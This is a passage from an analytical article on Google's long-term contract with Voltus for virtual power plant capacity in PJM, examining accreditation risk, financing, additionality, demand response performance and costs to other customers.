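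Golin had left Google by then, and Google and Voltus did not announce an agreement until June. But she referred to "what we signed," so Google had apparently signed something with Voltus months before the announcement. If she meant the agreement they later announced, it ran for three years, a fifth as long as the Enlight PPA. The similarity she saw was therefore probably in how the contracts divided the risks. In an ordinary PPA, Google pays for the electricity delivered and doesn't help the developer find land or guarantee how well the turbines run. Voltus offered to carry the seller's risks in a similar way.

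She helped make the deal on the buyer's side, and the companies that lost may remember it differently. Some may have been able to do the work but unwilling to promise a fixed amount of accredited capacity while PJM was changing its ratings. That would have been reasonable, since accredited demand response in PJM fell from 109% of the nominal amount to 69% in two years.

Google also tried paying to weatherize homes, Golin said, but could not get the savings accredited. A well-insulated house needs less power on a freezing morning, but without accreditation, Google couldn't have used those savings to show a utility that it had brought capacity.

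PPAs spread partly because many developers offered similar contracts, and one willing seller isn't enough to make a market. Shah, who founded the solar company SunEdison before his time in government, told Golin on the same episode that this problem would solve itself. In his experience, one company works out a contract, its law firm "somehow leaks" it, and everyone else uses it. Shah also said that all the hyperscalers had by then negotiated or signed a BYOC deal, though Google is still the only one Voltus has named.

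Voltus has presented the June agreement as a template, and Ryan Hledik of Brattle told Energy Central that the deal "creates a new pathway for bringing capacity online quickly." But the contract is confidential, so competitors can copy only its general structure unless Shah's prediction about the lawyers comes true.

### What a rating cut would cost

In a hypothetical example of accreditation risk, Voltus has promised Google 100 MW of accredited capacity and signed up customers for 111 MW of cuts, which is enough at PJM's current rating of 90%. PJM then lowers the rating to 70%, about where it was for 2026/27.

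- accredited capacity = 111 MW × 0.70 = about 78 MW
- shortfall = 100 MW − 78 MW = 22 MW
- promised cuts needed to fill the gap = 100 MW ÷ 0.70 = 143 MW, or 32 MW more than Voltus has

Voltus would be 22% short even if every customer could still cut as much as before. If it couldn't recruit another 32 MW in time, it would have to buy accredited capacity from someone else.

The cost depends on how Voltus pays its customers. The table assumes that Google pays $120,000 a year per accredited megawatt, that replacement capacity costs the same, and that customers normally get 70% of the money. It leaves out Voltus's running costs.

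| Millions of dollars a year | 90% rating | 70% rating, customers' pay stays fixed | 70% rating, customers' pay falls with the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google pays Voltus | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Voltus pays customers | 8.4 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| Voltus buys replacement capacity | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Left for Voltus | 3.6 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

If customers' pay is fixed, Voltus loses about three-quarters of its margin. If their pay follows the rating, customers bear most of the loss and their income drops by 22%. A supermarket that had borrowed to buy a battery would then bear accreditation risk, perhaps without knowing it. Golin said that Voltus took this risk away from Google, but nobody has said publicly whether Voltus keeps it or passes some of it on.

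Applied to the full 1,170 MW, the same cut would leave Voltus 260 MW short. Replacing that capacity would cost about $31 million a year, if Voltus could find replacements. A lower rating would apply to every seller of demand response, so the 7,714 MW that aggregators offered in the latest auction would shrink by about 1,500 accredited megawatts. Voltus and all its competitors would be looking for replacements at once, in a region already short of capacity, and Voltus would owe PJM a penalty for any capacity it had sold in the auction but couldn't deliver.

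A wind farm with an ordinary energy PPA is much less exposed. If PJM cut its rating for wind, the farm might lose some capacity income, but its buyer would keep paying for every megawatt-hour.

Other VPP companies have run into this problem. Wood Mackenzie found that the number of VPP deployments and buyers grew by more than a third in a year while total capacity grew by only 13.7%, as Latitude Media reported in September 2025. Ben Hertz-Shargel, who leads the firm's research on such resources, attributed the slower growth in capacity to limits on enrollment in utility programs and to changes in how power markets accredit capacity.

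Without the fixed rating that PJM's rejected BYONC rules offered, Voltus has to manage the problem through its contracts.

### The two contracts, term by term

The table compares a typical wind or solar PPA with what Google and Voltus have disclosed. Entries marked "inferred" are likely given how BYOC works, but neither company has confirmed them.

| Term | Typical wind or solar PPA | Google–Voltus contract | What Voltus has said or done about the difference |
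|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Electricity, by the metered megawatt-hour | Accredited capacity, by PJM's formula | Argues that the long-term price is what counts |
| Length | 10 to 20 years | Three years in June, through 2040 since October | Extended the contract |
| Buyer's credit | The buyer pays the company that owns the plant | Google pays Voltus, and Voltus pays participants | Nothing public |
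| Collateral | The plant, its land rights and its grid connection | Customer contracts, software, meters and perhaps some batteries (inferred) | Plans batteries at thousands of buildings |
| Performance risk | The seller earns less in a calm or cloudy month | Voltus must deliver a set amount of accredited capacity (inferred) | Signed up more capacity than the first phase needs |
| Customer turnover | None | Participants can move, close or lose interest | Seeks commitments through 2040 |
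| Rule changes | Rarely affect how much output counts | Can change how many megawatts count | Takes the accreditation risk |

The contracts most resemble power purchase agreements in their length. A business that joins in 2027 could have a contract of about thirteen years, slightly shorter than the Enlight PPA. In June, length would have been one of the weakest parts of Guernsey's comparison.

Other buyers may not follow Google that far. On Latitude Media's podcast, Janous said data center companies will pay almost any price for capacity that gets them through the next two years, but few want to commit to expensive power for 30 years. He pointed to several giant power projects in Ohio, Pennsylvania and elsewhere that had developers and lenders but no customer with a 20-year contract. Golin agreed that hyperscalers find it very hard to plan more than five years ahead. She said companies replace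 their chips about every 18 months, while utilities plan 30 years ahead.

Guernsey first described BYOC as a bridge to the early 2030s, when new gas plants should come online. A buyer that wants capacity only until then will offer Voltus a short contract at a high price. Such a contract could make Voltus a lot of money without financing many batteries, and it would resemble ordinary demand response sold to a richer customer more than a PPA.

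#### Whose promise the bank sees

Google's parent, Alphabet, has one of the strongest credit ratings of any company, so a lender has little reason to worry about whether Google can pay. In a solar PPA, Google pays the company that owns the farm, and the lender can usually take over the contract if the owner defaults. In the Voltus deal, Google pays Voltus, which then pays participants such as supermarkets. A supermarket that borrows to install a battery can show its bank a promise from Voltus, a private company that had to raise $225 million in October to pay for its growth.

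Home batteries can add another intermediary. For a Sunrun battery in Google's VPP, Google would pay Voltus, Voltus would pay Sunrun, and Sunrun would pass part of the money to the household. Any of these companies could fail, or could disagree with the next one about how much the batteries delivered.

Solar developers usually address this problem by putting each project in a separate company that owns the equipment, holds the PPA and can survive the developer's bankruptcy. Voltus could likewise put Google's contract in a separate company and require that company to pay participants before it pays Voltus. Google could also promise to deal with the participants directly if Voltus failed. Either arrangement would make the contract much more like a PPA for the people who borrow against it. Voltus hasn't said whether either is in place.

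#### What the bank could take

If a solar developer defaults on its loan, the lender can take over the solar farm and keep selling power under the PPA. A lender to a VPP made of thermostats and factory schedules would get customer contracts, software and metering devices, but the VPP's capacity would still depend on foremen being willing to stop production lines.

For that kind of VPP, the lack of collateral may not matter much, because Voltus needs little money to build one. Shah told Latitude Media that Voltus installs about $2,000 of equipment at each commercial site. If the average site could cut its demand by 200 kW, Voltus would need 6,500 sites and about $13 million of equipment to reach 1,300 MW. Voltus would also have to pay salespeople, but it could probably cover both costs from its own funds.

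The cost is harder to recover in homes, where $2,000 of equipment would take more than 18 years to pay for itself at the roughly $108 a year that one thermostat's capacity is worth. Shah concluded that the investment doesn't make financial sense and that utilities should share data from the smart meters they have already installed. Golin thought a company might still spend the money if it was confident of the future income.

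Voltus needs long-term loans mostly for batteries, which are better collateral than thermostats but worse than a solar farm. If Voltus defaulted, the lender would have to remove each battery from a site such as a supermarket, or leave it there and find a new operator. Leaving it there might work well enough if another aggregator wanted to take over.

#### Thousands of small sites

Spreading a VPP over thousands of sites has a real advantage. A storm that damages a wind farm's only connection to the grid can shut down the whole project, while a VPP hardly notices the loss of one warehouse. Suppose each of 6,500 equal sites delivers its promised cut 90% of the time, and one site's failure tells you nothing about the next. The standard deviation of the total is then:

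- √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 6,500) = about 0.4 percentage points

Total delivery would almost always be between 89% and 91%. Few power plants are that predictable on any given afternoon.

Real sites aren't independent, however. Factories close for the same holidays, households get tired of warm rooms at the same point in a heat wave, and a fault in Voltus's software could affect every site at once. Demand response across PJM delivered 72% of its commitment on June 24, 2025, which would be practically impossible if thousands of sites each had an independent 90% chance of delivering. A lender would want to see how Voltus's own customers performed that day and on many others, but those results are hard to get because PJM can go years without calling on demand response. A wind developer can give a lender years of wind measurements before construction starts.

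Participant turnover has no real counterpart in wind or solar, because turbines and panels stay where they are installed. If 10% of participants left each year, only about a quarter of the original group would remain after thirteen years. To keep 1,300 MW of promised cuts, Voltus would have to replace 130 MW every year, or 1,690 MW over the period, which is more than it originally recruited. At 5% a year, about half would remain and the replacements would total 845 MW.

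These rates are only examples. To limit turnover, Voltus asks participants to commit through 2040, and payments that last that long give them a good reason to stay. But a commitment won't keep a bankrupt factory open, and a family that sells its house can't easily bind the buyers to it. The surplus of customers in the first phase may be more useful, since Voltus can replace a warehouse more quickly than a solar developer can replace a solar farm. If Google's contract allows substitutions freely, Voltus can plan for turnover as a recruiting expense, though its lender has to believe that it will still be good at recruiting in 2035.

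#### A contract that suits the buyer better than the bank

Voltus made its contract resemble a PPA by taking on the risks that other VPP companies had wanted Google to share. For Google, the resemblance may be very close, because it pays a known seller for a known quantity and the seller is responsible for the rest.

A bank that lends to Voltus has to consider what happens if PJM changes a formula, customers leave or the virtual power plant underperforms in a heat wave, because Voltus has promised to absorb the cost in each case. A wind developer also takes on its project's risks, but most of them involve weather and machinery, which engineers and insurers have studied for decades.

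Suppose a lender applied the solar farm's test to Voltus's margin on 100 MW, requiring $1.30 of cash for every $1 due on a thirteen-year loan at 6%. At today's 90% rating, the $3.6 million margin would support a loan of roughly $25 million. If the lender required Voltus to be able to make its loan payments even if the rating fell to 70%, as in the earlier example, and its payments to customers stayed fixed, the loan would shrink to about $6 million, even though Google's credit would be just as good.

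Google could close much of that gap by agreeing to pay for 111 MW of tested demand reductions, whatever rating PJM gave them. Voltus's lenders would prefer that contract, but Google would like it less because Google would be short of accredited capacity if the rating fell. The two companies could also share the risk, and may already do so. Voltus could, for example, cover the first ten points of any drop in the rating.

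### Whether lenders will finance a VPP

Shah told Latitude Media that more than 50 companies of this kind came to the Energy Department's loan office while he ran it. He told them, "These contracts are not bankable," and offered to help fix the contracts. Shah was describing the industry before Google's contract, and by early 2026 he thought the problem was on its way to being solved. As evidence, he said investors had offered Guernsey three times what she was trying to raise.

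Voltus raised the money by selling shares. Its investors accept the risk of losing everything because they could make many times what they put in. A bank gets only its interest, so it needs far more certainty about the next thirteen years. PPAs made wind and solar cheap to finance by bringing in lenders such as banks. The October round is encouraging for Google because it shows that investors believe in Voltus as a company, but it doesn't show whether a bank would accept the contract as security.

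An older example from California suggests that a bank might finance a virtual power plant (VPP). In 2014 the utility Southern California Edison chose the startup Advanced Microgrid Solutions to supply 50 MW from batteries inside customers' buildings, under ten-year contracts. Two years later the investment bank Macquarie agreed to provide about $200 million for the batteries. Like Voltus's VPP will be, the project was spread over many sites and depended on a long-term commitment from a single financially strong buyer.

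Two things made the project that Macquarie funded easier to finance. The whole fleet consisted of batteries, so equipment backed Macquarie's money. The buyer was a utility that set out in the contract what the batteries had to do, so the seller depended less on a grid operator's changing formula. A Voltus project would be quite similar if it used only new batteries and Google paid a fixed amount for each one that passed its tests. A project that mixed batteries with thermostats and factory schedules would be much harder for a lender to assess.

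Shah doubts that batteries will ever have contracts as complete as a solar farm's. A PPA can cover nearly everything a solar farm earns. He said a battery is "always merchant," meaning at least part of its income depends on market prices, because a data center's contract is only one of about six ways it can make money. For example, he said, a battery behind a Walmart store in New Jersey could supply capacity for a data center, lower the store's own bills and help the local utility put off an upgrade to its wires.

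This makes the battery a better investment but more complicated to lend against, because the bank has to judge several kinds of income that may conflict on a hot afternoon. Shah had spent three years persuading investment funds to accept this uncertainty, and said many funds with $20 billion or $30 billion were now willing to. The bill savings in the earlier battery example are this kind of income.

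Shah had also hoped that PJM's backstop purchase would be a second source of long contracts. He expected VPP companies to bid 1,000 MW into it, and Latitude Media reported in June that Voltus was considering a bid. Because PJM has delayed the purchase, most long contracts will have to come from private buyers for now. Funds that accept market risk can provide some of the financing, but they expect higher returns than a bank lending against a PPA. At a discount rate of 12% instead of 8%, thirteen years of payments at $120,000 a year are worth about $771,000 today instead of $948,000. Voltus would need cheaper batteries or a higher price from Google to make up the difference.

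## Whether the contracts add capacity and spare other customers cost

Other electricity customers in PJM benefit from Google's contract only if it adds capacity that would not otherwise have been available, that capacity works on a hot evening, and any savings exceed the costs they bear. Voltus's borrowing costs matter little to them.

### Customers who might have joined anyway

Three auctions in a row at the price cap have not ended PJM's shortage, which suggests that a high price for one year at a time isn't enough. After the July auction, Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy said the current system fails to "bring online new capacity or stimulate demand response" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). If she is right, a contract through 2040 may reach customers that the auction can't.

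But customers were joining demand response programs before Google paid anyone. PJM's *2025 Load Response Activity Report* (2025) counts 16,355 sites that had sold demand response as capacity, totaling 7,414 MW. PJM's *2026 Load Response Activity Report* (2026) counts 20,883 sites and 8,821 MW. The increase of about 1,400 MW is more than the 1,300 MW of promised cuts that Google's contract requires over several years. The megawatts may not be fully comparable, since some charts use summer capacity in one edition and winter capacity in the other, so the 28% rise in sites is the safer comparison.

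The auction price had just risen ninefold, so Voltus would probably have found some of Google's megawatts without Google's help. But the increase brought in only about a quarter more sites, which fits Guernsey's view that price alone won't persuade the remaining sites.

Aggregators' offers for later years have not grown, partly because of PJM. After poor performance in summer 2025, PJM told aggregators that had delivered less than 85% of their commitments to lower the existing megawatts in their plans for the 2027/28 auction, unless they could show that their customers would do better. In Langbein's example, an aggregator with 300 MW of existing customers could offer only 263.5 MW from them. Some of the missing megawatts may therefore belong to customers who were willing to sign up but responded poorly.

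#### Poached customers

Guernsey promised that the gigawatt would be in addition to Voltus's existing bids, but Voltus could still count customers who switch from a rival. A warehouse with a one-year deal would have good reason to switch for thirteen years of income, though PJM would gain nothing directly from it.

But the rival may already have sold that capacity for delivery years up to May 2029. It would then have to recruit a replacement or pay PJM's charge for missing capacity. Taking a rival's customer could therefore indirectly add a new one, at least while willing customers remain.

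PJM's proposed test for new sites would have caught most of this switching. Without that test, outsiders can check whether total demand response in PJM rises by roughly the amount Google is funding, but they would have to guess how much it would have risen without that funding.

#### New batteries and old production lines

A new battery is the clearest case of added capacity, but the business might have bought it without the contract to lower its electricity bill. In the earlier battery example, the long contract changed the decision only at battery prices between about $190 and $290 per kilowatt-hour. The business would probably have bought a cheaper battery anyway, and it would need a subsidy or a better price from Google to buy a more expensive one.

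Batteries that households already own are harder to assess. Voltus can get very little more power at 6 p.m. from a battery that normally discharges then to avoid expensive evening power, but nearly all the power from a battery kept full in case of a blackout is extra.

A factory that signs up for the first time builds nothing, since it could always have stopped its production line, but it gives PJM the right to ask it to stop. That is still useful capacity, because the alternative in a severe shortage is to disconnect customers who never agreed to it. But such factories are also the customers most likely to sign up without Google when the auction price is high, because they don't need a loan.

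#### Capacity that replaces other capacity

New capacity from these contracts may not raise the region's total if PJM buys less elsewhere. When PJM filed its plan for the backstop purchase in July, it intended to subtract from its target any verified new capacity that large loads bring through private contracts, according to Power Magazine. If PJM had accepted all 1,170 MW from Google and Voltus, its original target of 6,831 MW would have fallen by about a sixth, and the region would have ended up with no more capacity than it would have had without the contract.

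Other customers would still have saved money, because Google would have paid for that sixth in their place. The revised purchase may be as small as 630 MW, and if PJM keeps the same rule, Google's contract could make all of it unnecessary.

In ordinary auctions, the shortage strengthens the case that the contracts add capacity. PJM is buying almost everything sellers offer, so another 1,170 MW would not displace a gas plant. If the region returned to a surplus in the 2030s, some of Google's capacity could instead lead an old plant to close a few years sooner.

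### How demand response performed in 2025 and 2026

On six days in the summer of 2025, PJM called on customers who had sold demand response as capacity. The table uses the nominal megawatts in Langbein's figures.

| Day in 2025 | Where PJM called | Average length | Committed MW | Delivered MW | All sellers | Aggregators only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 23 | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion | 7 hours | 1,387 | 876 | 63% | 63% |
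| June 24 | Whole region | 7 hours | 4,053 | 2,936 | 72% | 64% |
| June 25 | Mid-Atlantic, Dominion and Allegheny Power | 4 hours | 1,687 | 1,041 | 62% | 60% |
| July 28 | Baltimore, Washington and Dominion | 5 hours | 571 | 386 | 68% | 66% |
| July 29 | Whole region | 6 hours | 4,038 | 2,607 | 65% | 57% |
| August 11 | Baltimore | 10 hours | 226 | 120 | 53% | 53% |

Over the six days, sellers delivered 67% of what they had promised. Utilities that run their own programs delivered 112%, and aggregators delivered 61%. If Google's VPP did as well as the average aggregator, 1,300 MW of promised cuts would produce about 790 MW.

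Voltus could do much better than that. According to S&P Global's *Summer power demand response performance in PJM 'well below' historic levels* (2025), it was unclear which aggregators had overperformed and which had underperformed. Kevin Hatch, a senior manager in PJM's control room operations, called the summer's performance "very concerning." Langbein said results had historically been above 90%, although his list of past events includes 78% for 2019/20.

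Demand response makes up about 6,000 MW, or 4%, of the accredited capacity that PJM has bought for 2026/27, according to PJM (2025). If a third of it is not delivered, the loss is about equal to the output of two large nuclear reactors.

Tests gave PJM very little warning of shortfalls in real events. In 2019/20, real events produced 78% of commitments, while tests produced 150%. Langbein says a test lasts two hours and comes with notice the day before, so a factory manager can plan around it. The June calls lasted up to seven hours and came with only an hour or two of notice.

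#### July, September and October 2026

PJM called demand response across the whole region for eight hours on July 2, 2026, and nine hours on July 3. Aggregators expected to cut 6,113 MW on the first day and 5,037 MW on the second, according to *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026). Such estimates turned out too high in 2025, when aggregators delivered an average of 61% of their commitments. The same percentage of the July 2 estimate would be about 3,700 MW, although the 61% was measured against commitments rather than same-day estimates.

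At 5:36 p.m. on July 2, PJM also ordered every available customer in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones to cut their electricity use immediately, without the usual warning period. A VPP spread evenly across PJM could give those zones only a small part of its capacity. Two of the six calls for cuts in 2025 also covered only that part of the grid or Baltimore alone.

PJM had used demand response on nine days in 2026 by October 15, according to EconoTimes' *PJM Uses Demand Response on Nine Days Amid Rising Data Center Load* (2026). Several were outside the usual summer peak. On September 1, PJM used demand response in the hours after sunset, when solar output falls faster than demand (PJM, 2026). Later that month, it used demand response earlier in the day, while many power plants were closed for maintenance.

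These evening and autumn calls suit batteries better than thermostats. In October a house may have little air conditioning to turn down, but a full battery can still discharge.

### Two ways to score the same cut

PJM's results depend heavily on which of the two measures it uses. Take the earlier factory again, with its 10 MW peak load, its promised level of 4 MW and its 7 MW baseline, and suppose it misses its target and stops at 5.5 MW:

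- PJM's score = (peak load − metered load) ÷ (peak load − promised level) = (10 − 5.5) ÷ (10 − 4) = 75%
- market monitor's score = (baseline − metered load) ÷ (baseline − promised level) = (7 − 5.5) ÷ (7 − 4) = 50%

PJM gives the factory credit for 4.5 MW, but the operator in the control room has gained only 1.5 MW.

The difference was especially large on January 25, 2026, when PJM called on demand response around Baltimore, Washington and Virginia from 2:30 p.m. to 7 p.m. PJM put performance at about 100%. Monitoring Analytics' *January 25, 2026, Pre-Emergency Load Management Performance FAQ* (2026) puts it at about 50% in one place and 58% in another.

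One cause was that January 25 was a Sunday. A store that closes on Sundays was probably using less than its promised level before the call, so PJM's method would credit it with more than it had sold, even if it did nothing in response. The other cause was that PJM counts a site with unusually high demand as zero instead of subtracting the excess. In the monitor's hypothetical example, two sites have each sold 15 MW. During the call, one is 5 MW below its peak load and the other is 10 MW above it. PJM would score the pair at 17%, while the monitor would score them at minus 17% because together they are using 5 MW more than their combined peak.

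PJM's method makes sense for checking whether a customer stayed below the demand limit it sold, as a closed store does. But PJM's forecast for that Sunday already assumes the store is closed, so calling on it doesn't help the operators. They need to know how far demand will fall below the forecast, and the monitor's method comes closer to measuring that.

The monitor's percentages also have a weakness, because a factory that would have used 4.1 MW and drops to 4 MW scores 100% for cutting only 0.1 MW. The size of the cut in megawatts matters more for reliability than either percentage.

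Winter Storm Elliott, in December 2022, is the extreme case. Langbein lists a score of 125% for events in that delivery year but gives no figure in megawatts. Monitoring Analytics found that customers' demand was already low when PJM called on them, so they needed to cut very little to reach their promised levels. An aggregator could therefore truthfully report that its customers had exceeded their commitments even if they had barely changed what they were doing.

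#### What the aggregators say

CPower, one of Voltus's competitors, responded to the 2025 results by telling S&P Global that its customers had provided an estimated 38 GWh of relief to US grids from January through September, 137% more than in all of 2024. That estimate measures how much relief customers provided, but not whether they delivered what CPower had sold.

The trade group Advanced Energy United makes a similar argument in *This Summer's Weather Highlighted the Critical Role of Demand Response*. In summer 2025, PJM called on businesses that it had not needed in earlier summers, sometimes on several days. On this view, many customers were getting their first real practice, and their performance should improve with experience. The January results don't establish whether it did, because PJM's method shows a large improvement and the monitor's shows none.

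After talking to aggregators about the January call, the monitor concluded that some customers had chosen not to respond and that many appeared unable to respond in extreme cold. More practice can help a customer who forgot the procedure, but it won't help a business that needs its heating on a freezing evening, when PJM may need that business to use less power.

Batteries avoid some of these problems because an aggregator can switch them on remotely and meter their output directly. But for 2027/28 PJM rated even a ten-hour stand-alone battery at 78%, well below demand response, according to Energy Central's *PJM's ELCC Class Ratings Show the Vital Role of Demand Response*. If Voltus fills a VPP with four-hour batteries and sells it as demand response, Voltus has to make sure PJM isn't crediting the VPP for hours the batteries can't cover.

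### Long days and repeated calls

A business that joined a demand response program during the years in the 2010s when calls were rare could collect payments for doing almost nothing. With nine days of calls in 2026, participants have to do more to earn the money.

A factory's decision depends on the cost of stopping. Suppose stopping cuts its demand by 1 MW and costs it $2,000 an hour in lost production. The factory receives 70% of the capacity payment, or about $75,000 a year at current prices. It also receives an energy payment for each hour it stops, here taken as $1,134, the average offer on June 24, 2025.

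- net cost of responding = $2,000 − $1,134 = $866 per hour
- hours before this cost uses up the capacity payment = $75,000 ÷ $866 = about 87 hours

Nine eight-hour calls would total 72 hours. PJM didn't call everyone on every day in 2026, so the factory would still have made money, but another bad month could have erased the profit. A supermarket that lets its freezer temperatures drift might lose almost nothing and keep taking part for years.

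Since the 2024/25 delivery year, PJM has also been able to make calls that carry no penalty for not responding. If the factory ignores such a call, it saves the $866. Before the winter of 2025/26, PJM told aggregators that customers should not decide for themselves whether responding was worth it, which suggests that some had done so.

In June 2026, FERC approved penalties for failing to respond to these ordinary calls, starting with the delivery year that begins in June 2028. The penalties will be half the rate PJM uses in a severe shortage. Langbein puts that rate at about $2,300 per megawatt-hour for 2027/28, so the new penalty would be about $1,150 if the rate stays similar. The factory would then lose more by ignoring a call ($1,150) than by responding ($866), provided its contract with the aggregator passes the penalty on. A factory that loses $2,500 an hour would still rather pay the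 penalty, since responding would cost it a net $1,366.

Monitoring Analytics objects that a customer could ignore every call and still make money. At PJM's current price and rating, a nominal megawatt earns about $107,000 a year before the aggregator takes its share. Penalties would reach that amount only after about 93 hours of complete failure. The monitor would instead withhold a customer's daily capacity payments, in proportion to its shortfall, until it performed or passed a test. It also objects that PJM will measure failures with the same method that gave credit to closed stores. PJM will then use the penalties to pay bonuses to customers who appear to have done more than they promised, which the monitor also opposes.

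Google's first year of capacity is due in 2027, before the new penalties begin. Voltus may have stricter terms in its own contracts, and it needs such terms to keep participants willing to take part through 2040.

Advanced Energy United reports that state legislators and others were concerned that calling on demand response before data centers could cause event "fatigue," which could drive existing customers away, discourage new ones and raise the price of the remaining demand response. PJM adopted the reverse sequence in its August plan, but FERC rejected it. For now, the homes and businesses in Google's VPP will respond before any data center has to, unless the data center has agreed otherwise.

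The July numbers don't clearly show customer fatigue. Expected cuts fell by 1,076 MW from Thursday, July 2, to Friday, July 3, but that Friday was a public holiday and many workplaces would have been closed. Aggregators expected larger cuts on Saturday than on Friday. Closures, weather and fatigue could all have contributed to Friday's drop, and a longer heat wave in an ordinary working week would be a better test.

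### When more capacity lowers the price

Data centers have already raised other customers' costs. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) estimates that they added $23.1 billion to capacity charges over three auctions, an average of about $7.7 billion per auction. Google's 1,170 MW is worth about $139 million a year at the latest price, less than 2% of that average.

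A small amount of capacity can still have a large effect because every buyer pays the clearing price. In a hypothetical market, the price stays at the $325 cap until sellers provide 100,000 MW, then falls by $32.50 for each additional 1,000 MW. A new data center raises the need for capacity by 1,000 MW, which shifts the whole demand curve by that amount.

| Situation | Capacity bought | Price per MW-day | Total yearly cost |
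|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus, before the data center | 104,000 MW | $195.00 | $7.40 billion |
| Surplus, data center brings nothing | 104,000 MW | $227.50 | $8.64 billion |
| Surplus, data center brings 1,000 MW | 105,000 MW | $195.00 | $7.47 billion |
| Shortage, data center brings nothing | 94,000 MW | $325.00 | $11.15 billion |
| Shortage, data center brings 1,000 MW | 95,000 MW | $325.00 | $11.27 billion |

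In the surplus market, a data center that brings no capacity raises the total cost by more than $1.2 billion. One that brings its own capacity adds only $71 million, the bill for its 1,000 MW. The best argument for Google's contract is that a company can prevent a large cost to other customers by paying a much smaller one itself.

In the shortage, the price is already at the cap, and the extra 1,000 MW doesn't lower it but adds $119 million to the total cost. If Voltus sold the capacity in the auction, customers across the region would share that cost. If Google paid Voltus and the capacity went to a utility at no charge, as in Guernsey's description of BYOC, they wouldn't pay it. Either way, the benefit to other customers is a lower risk of losing power.

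PJM is in the second kind of market now. The latest auction was 6,831 MW short, and 1,170 MW of accredited capacity from Google would have cut the shortfall to 5,661 MW but left the price at the $325 cap. The cap makes it harder for new data centers to raise prices further, but it also keeps new capacity from lowering them.

The cap covers one more auction, for 2029/30, unless regulators extend it again. If Voltus finishes the VPP around 2030 and PJM has enough capacity by then, Google's megawatts could start to save other customers money. The savings could come sooner if PJM took data centers out of its forecast, because the auction might then clear below the cap. The state advocates and the monitor asked for that change in November, Howland reported.

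#### Energy payments

Besides the cost of capacity, demand response involves energy payments to customers during a call, which buyers in the energy market ultimately fund. Monitoring Analytics puts these payments at $58.3 million for the five days of calls in June and July 2025, or about $1,100 per megawatt-hour.

The cuts on July 29 were particularly poor value. Customers had offered to reduce their power use for an average of $1,135 per megawatt-hour, but the market price averaged only $189. Top-ups accounted for $18.0 million of the day's $21.6 million.

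At the 2025 average, an eight-hour call on 1,300 MW would cost about $11.5 million if every participant responded and received these payments. With demand at 160,000 MW, other customers would recover that cost if the cuts lowered the market price by about $9 per megawatt-hour during those hours. That seems likely on a day when PJM is close to running out of power, but much less certain on a day like July 29, when the price was already modest.

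### The $100 billion estimate

In its June announcement, Voltus cited a Brattle analysis that found US consumers could save more than $100 billion over the next decade through better use of the existing grid, with VPPs and similar tools. Voltus didn't explain the analysis's method or assumptions in the announcement, or say who paid for the work.

The $10 billion a year is a national figure, equal to about $30 per person. It describes a possible saving from better use of the whole grid, so it can't be used to predict how Google's contract will affect a household's bill in Ohio.

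The basic idea is reasonable because much of a utility's cost doesn't depend on how much electricity it sells. Suppose a utility spends $10 billion a year on power plants and wires and sells 100 million MWh, which comes to $100 per MWh. If data centers buy another 10 million MWh and the utility builds nothing, the cost falls to about $91 per MWh for everyone. If the utility has to spend another $1.5 billion a year to serve them, the cost rises to about $105.

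A VPP can help a utility serve a data center without building another power plant by covering the few hours when it would otherwise need one. It can't replace a new substation beside the data center. Even when the utility avoids new construction, households save only if regulators set rates so that the data center pays its share of the existing costs. An estimate of the savings would be much higher if it assumed spare room on the grid and well-designed rates.

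### Paying people to use less

In *Google will pay you to use less power*, Cooter (2026) doubts that Google is building a power plant. Cooter writes that Google is "just paying people to turn off their appliances" so that others can use the electricity, and considers the announcement a public relations coup for a company whose industry is pushing prices up.

Cooter's description is fair for the thermostats and factory schedules, which generate no electricity. But a grid operator who is 100 MW short at 6 p.m. can close the gap with a turbine or with customers who agree to use 100 MW less. Paying volunteers is also better than the usual alternative, in which high prices force people to cut back without compensation. The description fits batteries less well, because they store energy when the grid has power to spare and can supply it when the grid is short.

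The criticism is stronger when applied to who pays for data center growth. A household that draws 3 kW at the system peak pays about $330 a year at the latest auction price if its supplier passes capacity costs on in full, compared with about $30 in 2024/25. The monitor attributes nearly half of recent capacity charges to data centers, so roughly $150 of that $330 could be due to them. A thermostat in Google's VPP brings in about $108 a year, before Voltus and any partner take their share.

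Such a household would still be better off joining. But its payment might not cover what data centers as a whole have added to its bill, and households without a smart thermostat get no payment. Google can't fix that with a 1,170 MW contract, and its data centers in the region are only part of the cause. Still, "economic benefits for local communities" is a generous description of payments that reach only some customers and may offset only part of the increase in their bills.

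### A gigawatt beside 30 gigawatts

With the same assumed conversion factor of 0.93, 1,170 MW of accredited capacity would cover about 1,260 MW of new peak demand. Google's contract would therefore cover about 4% of the roughly 30 GW that PJM expects data centers to add between 2024 and 2030.

Twenty-four contracts would total more than 31,000 MW of promised cuts, about four times the 7,800 MW of demand response that PJM had under contract for the summer of 2026 (PA Environment Daily, 2026) and almost a fifth of the record peak in July. Voltus and its competitors might find several more gigawatts, especially if batteries get cheaper, but they are unlikely to find 31. For St. John, the first open question about the approach is how many megawatts data center developers can secure.

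Each additional gigawatt would also be less useful than the one before. If VPPs cut demand in the highest hour of a hot day, the next-highest hours become the new peak. Participants then have to cut demand for longer, and a four-hour battery runs out before the shortage ends. PJM would probably lower its rating for demand response, and Voltus would have to recruit more customers to deliver the same accredited total.

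Data centers make this worse because they run all day and all year. David Souder, who directs system operations at PJM, explains in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* (2026) that most other demand eases in spring and autumn, when power plants close for repairs, but demand from data centers doesn't.

PJM called on demand response on October 13, 2026, even though it expected demand to peak at 112,447 MW, about a third below the July record. About 61,000 MW of generation was out of service that day, according to PJM's *Operations Update* (2026). PJM had started the summer with about 180,200 MW of generation. Subtracting the outages leaves about 119,200 MW, less than 7,000 MW above the expected demand, before allowing for reserves or the loss of solar output at sunset.

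Even if PJM called Google's entire VPP for eight hours on nine days a year, the cuts would equal less than 1% of the electricity used by the data centers whose peak the VPP covers. A VPP can help PJM through an evening like October 13, but power plants have to supply the data centers during the rest of the year, and those plants also need to shut down for repairs.
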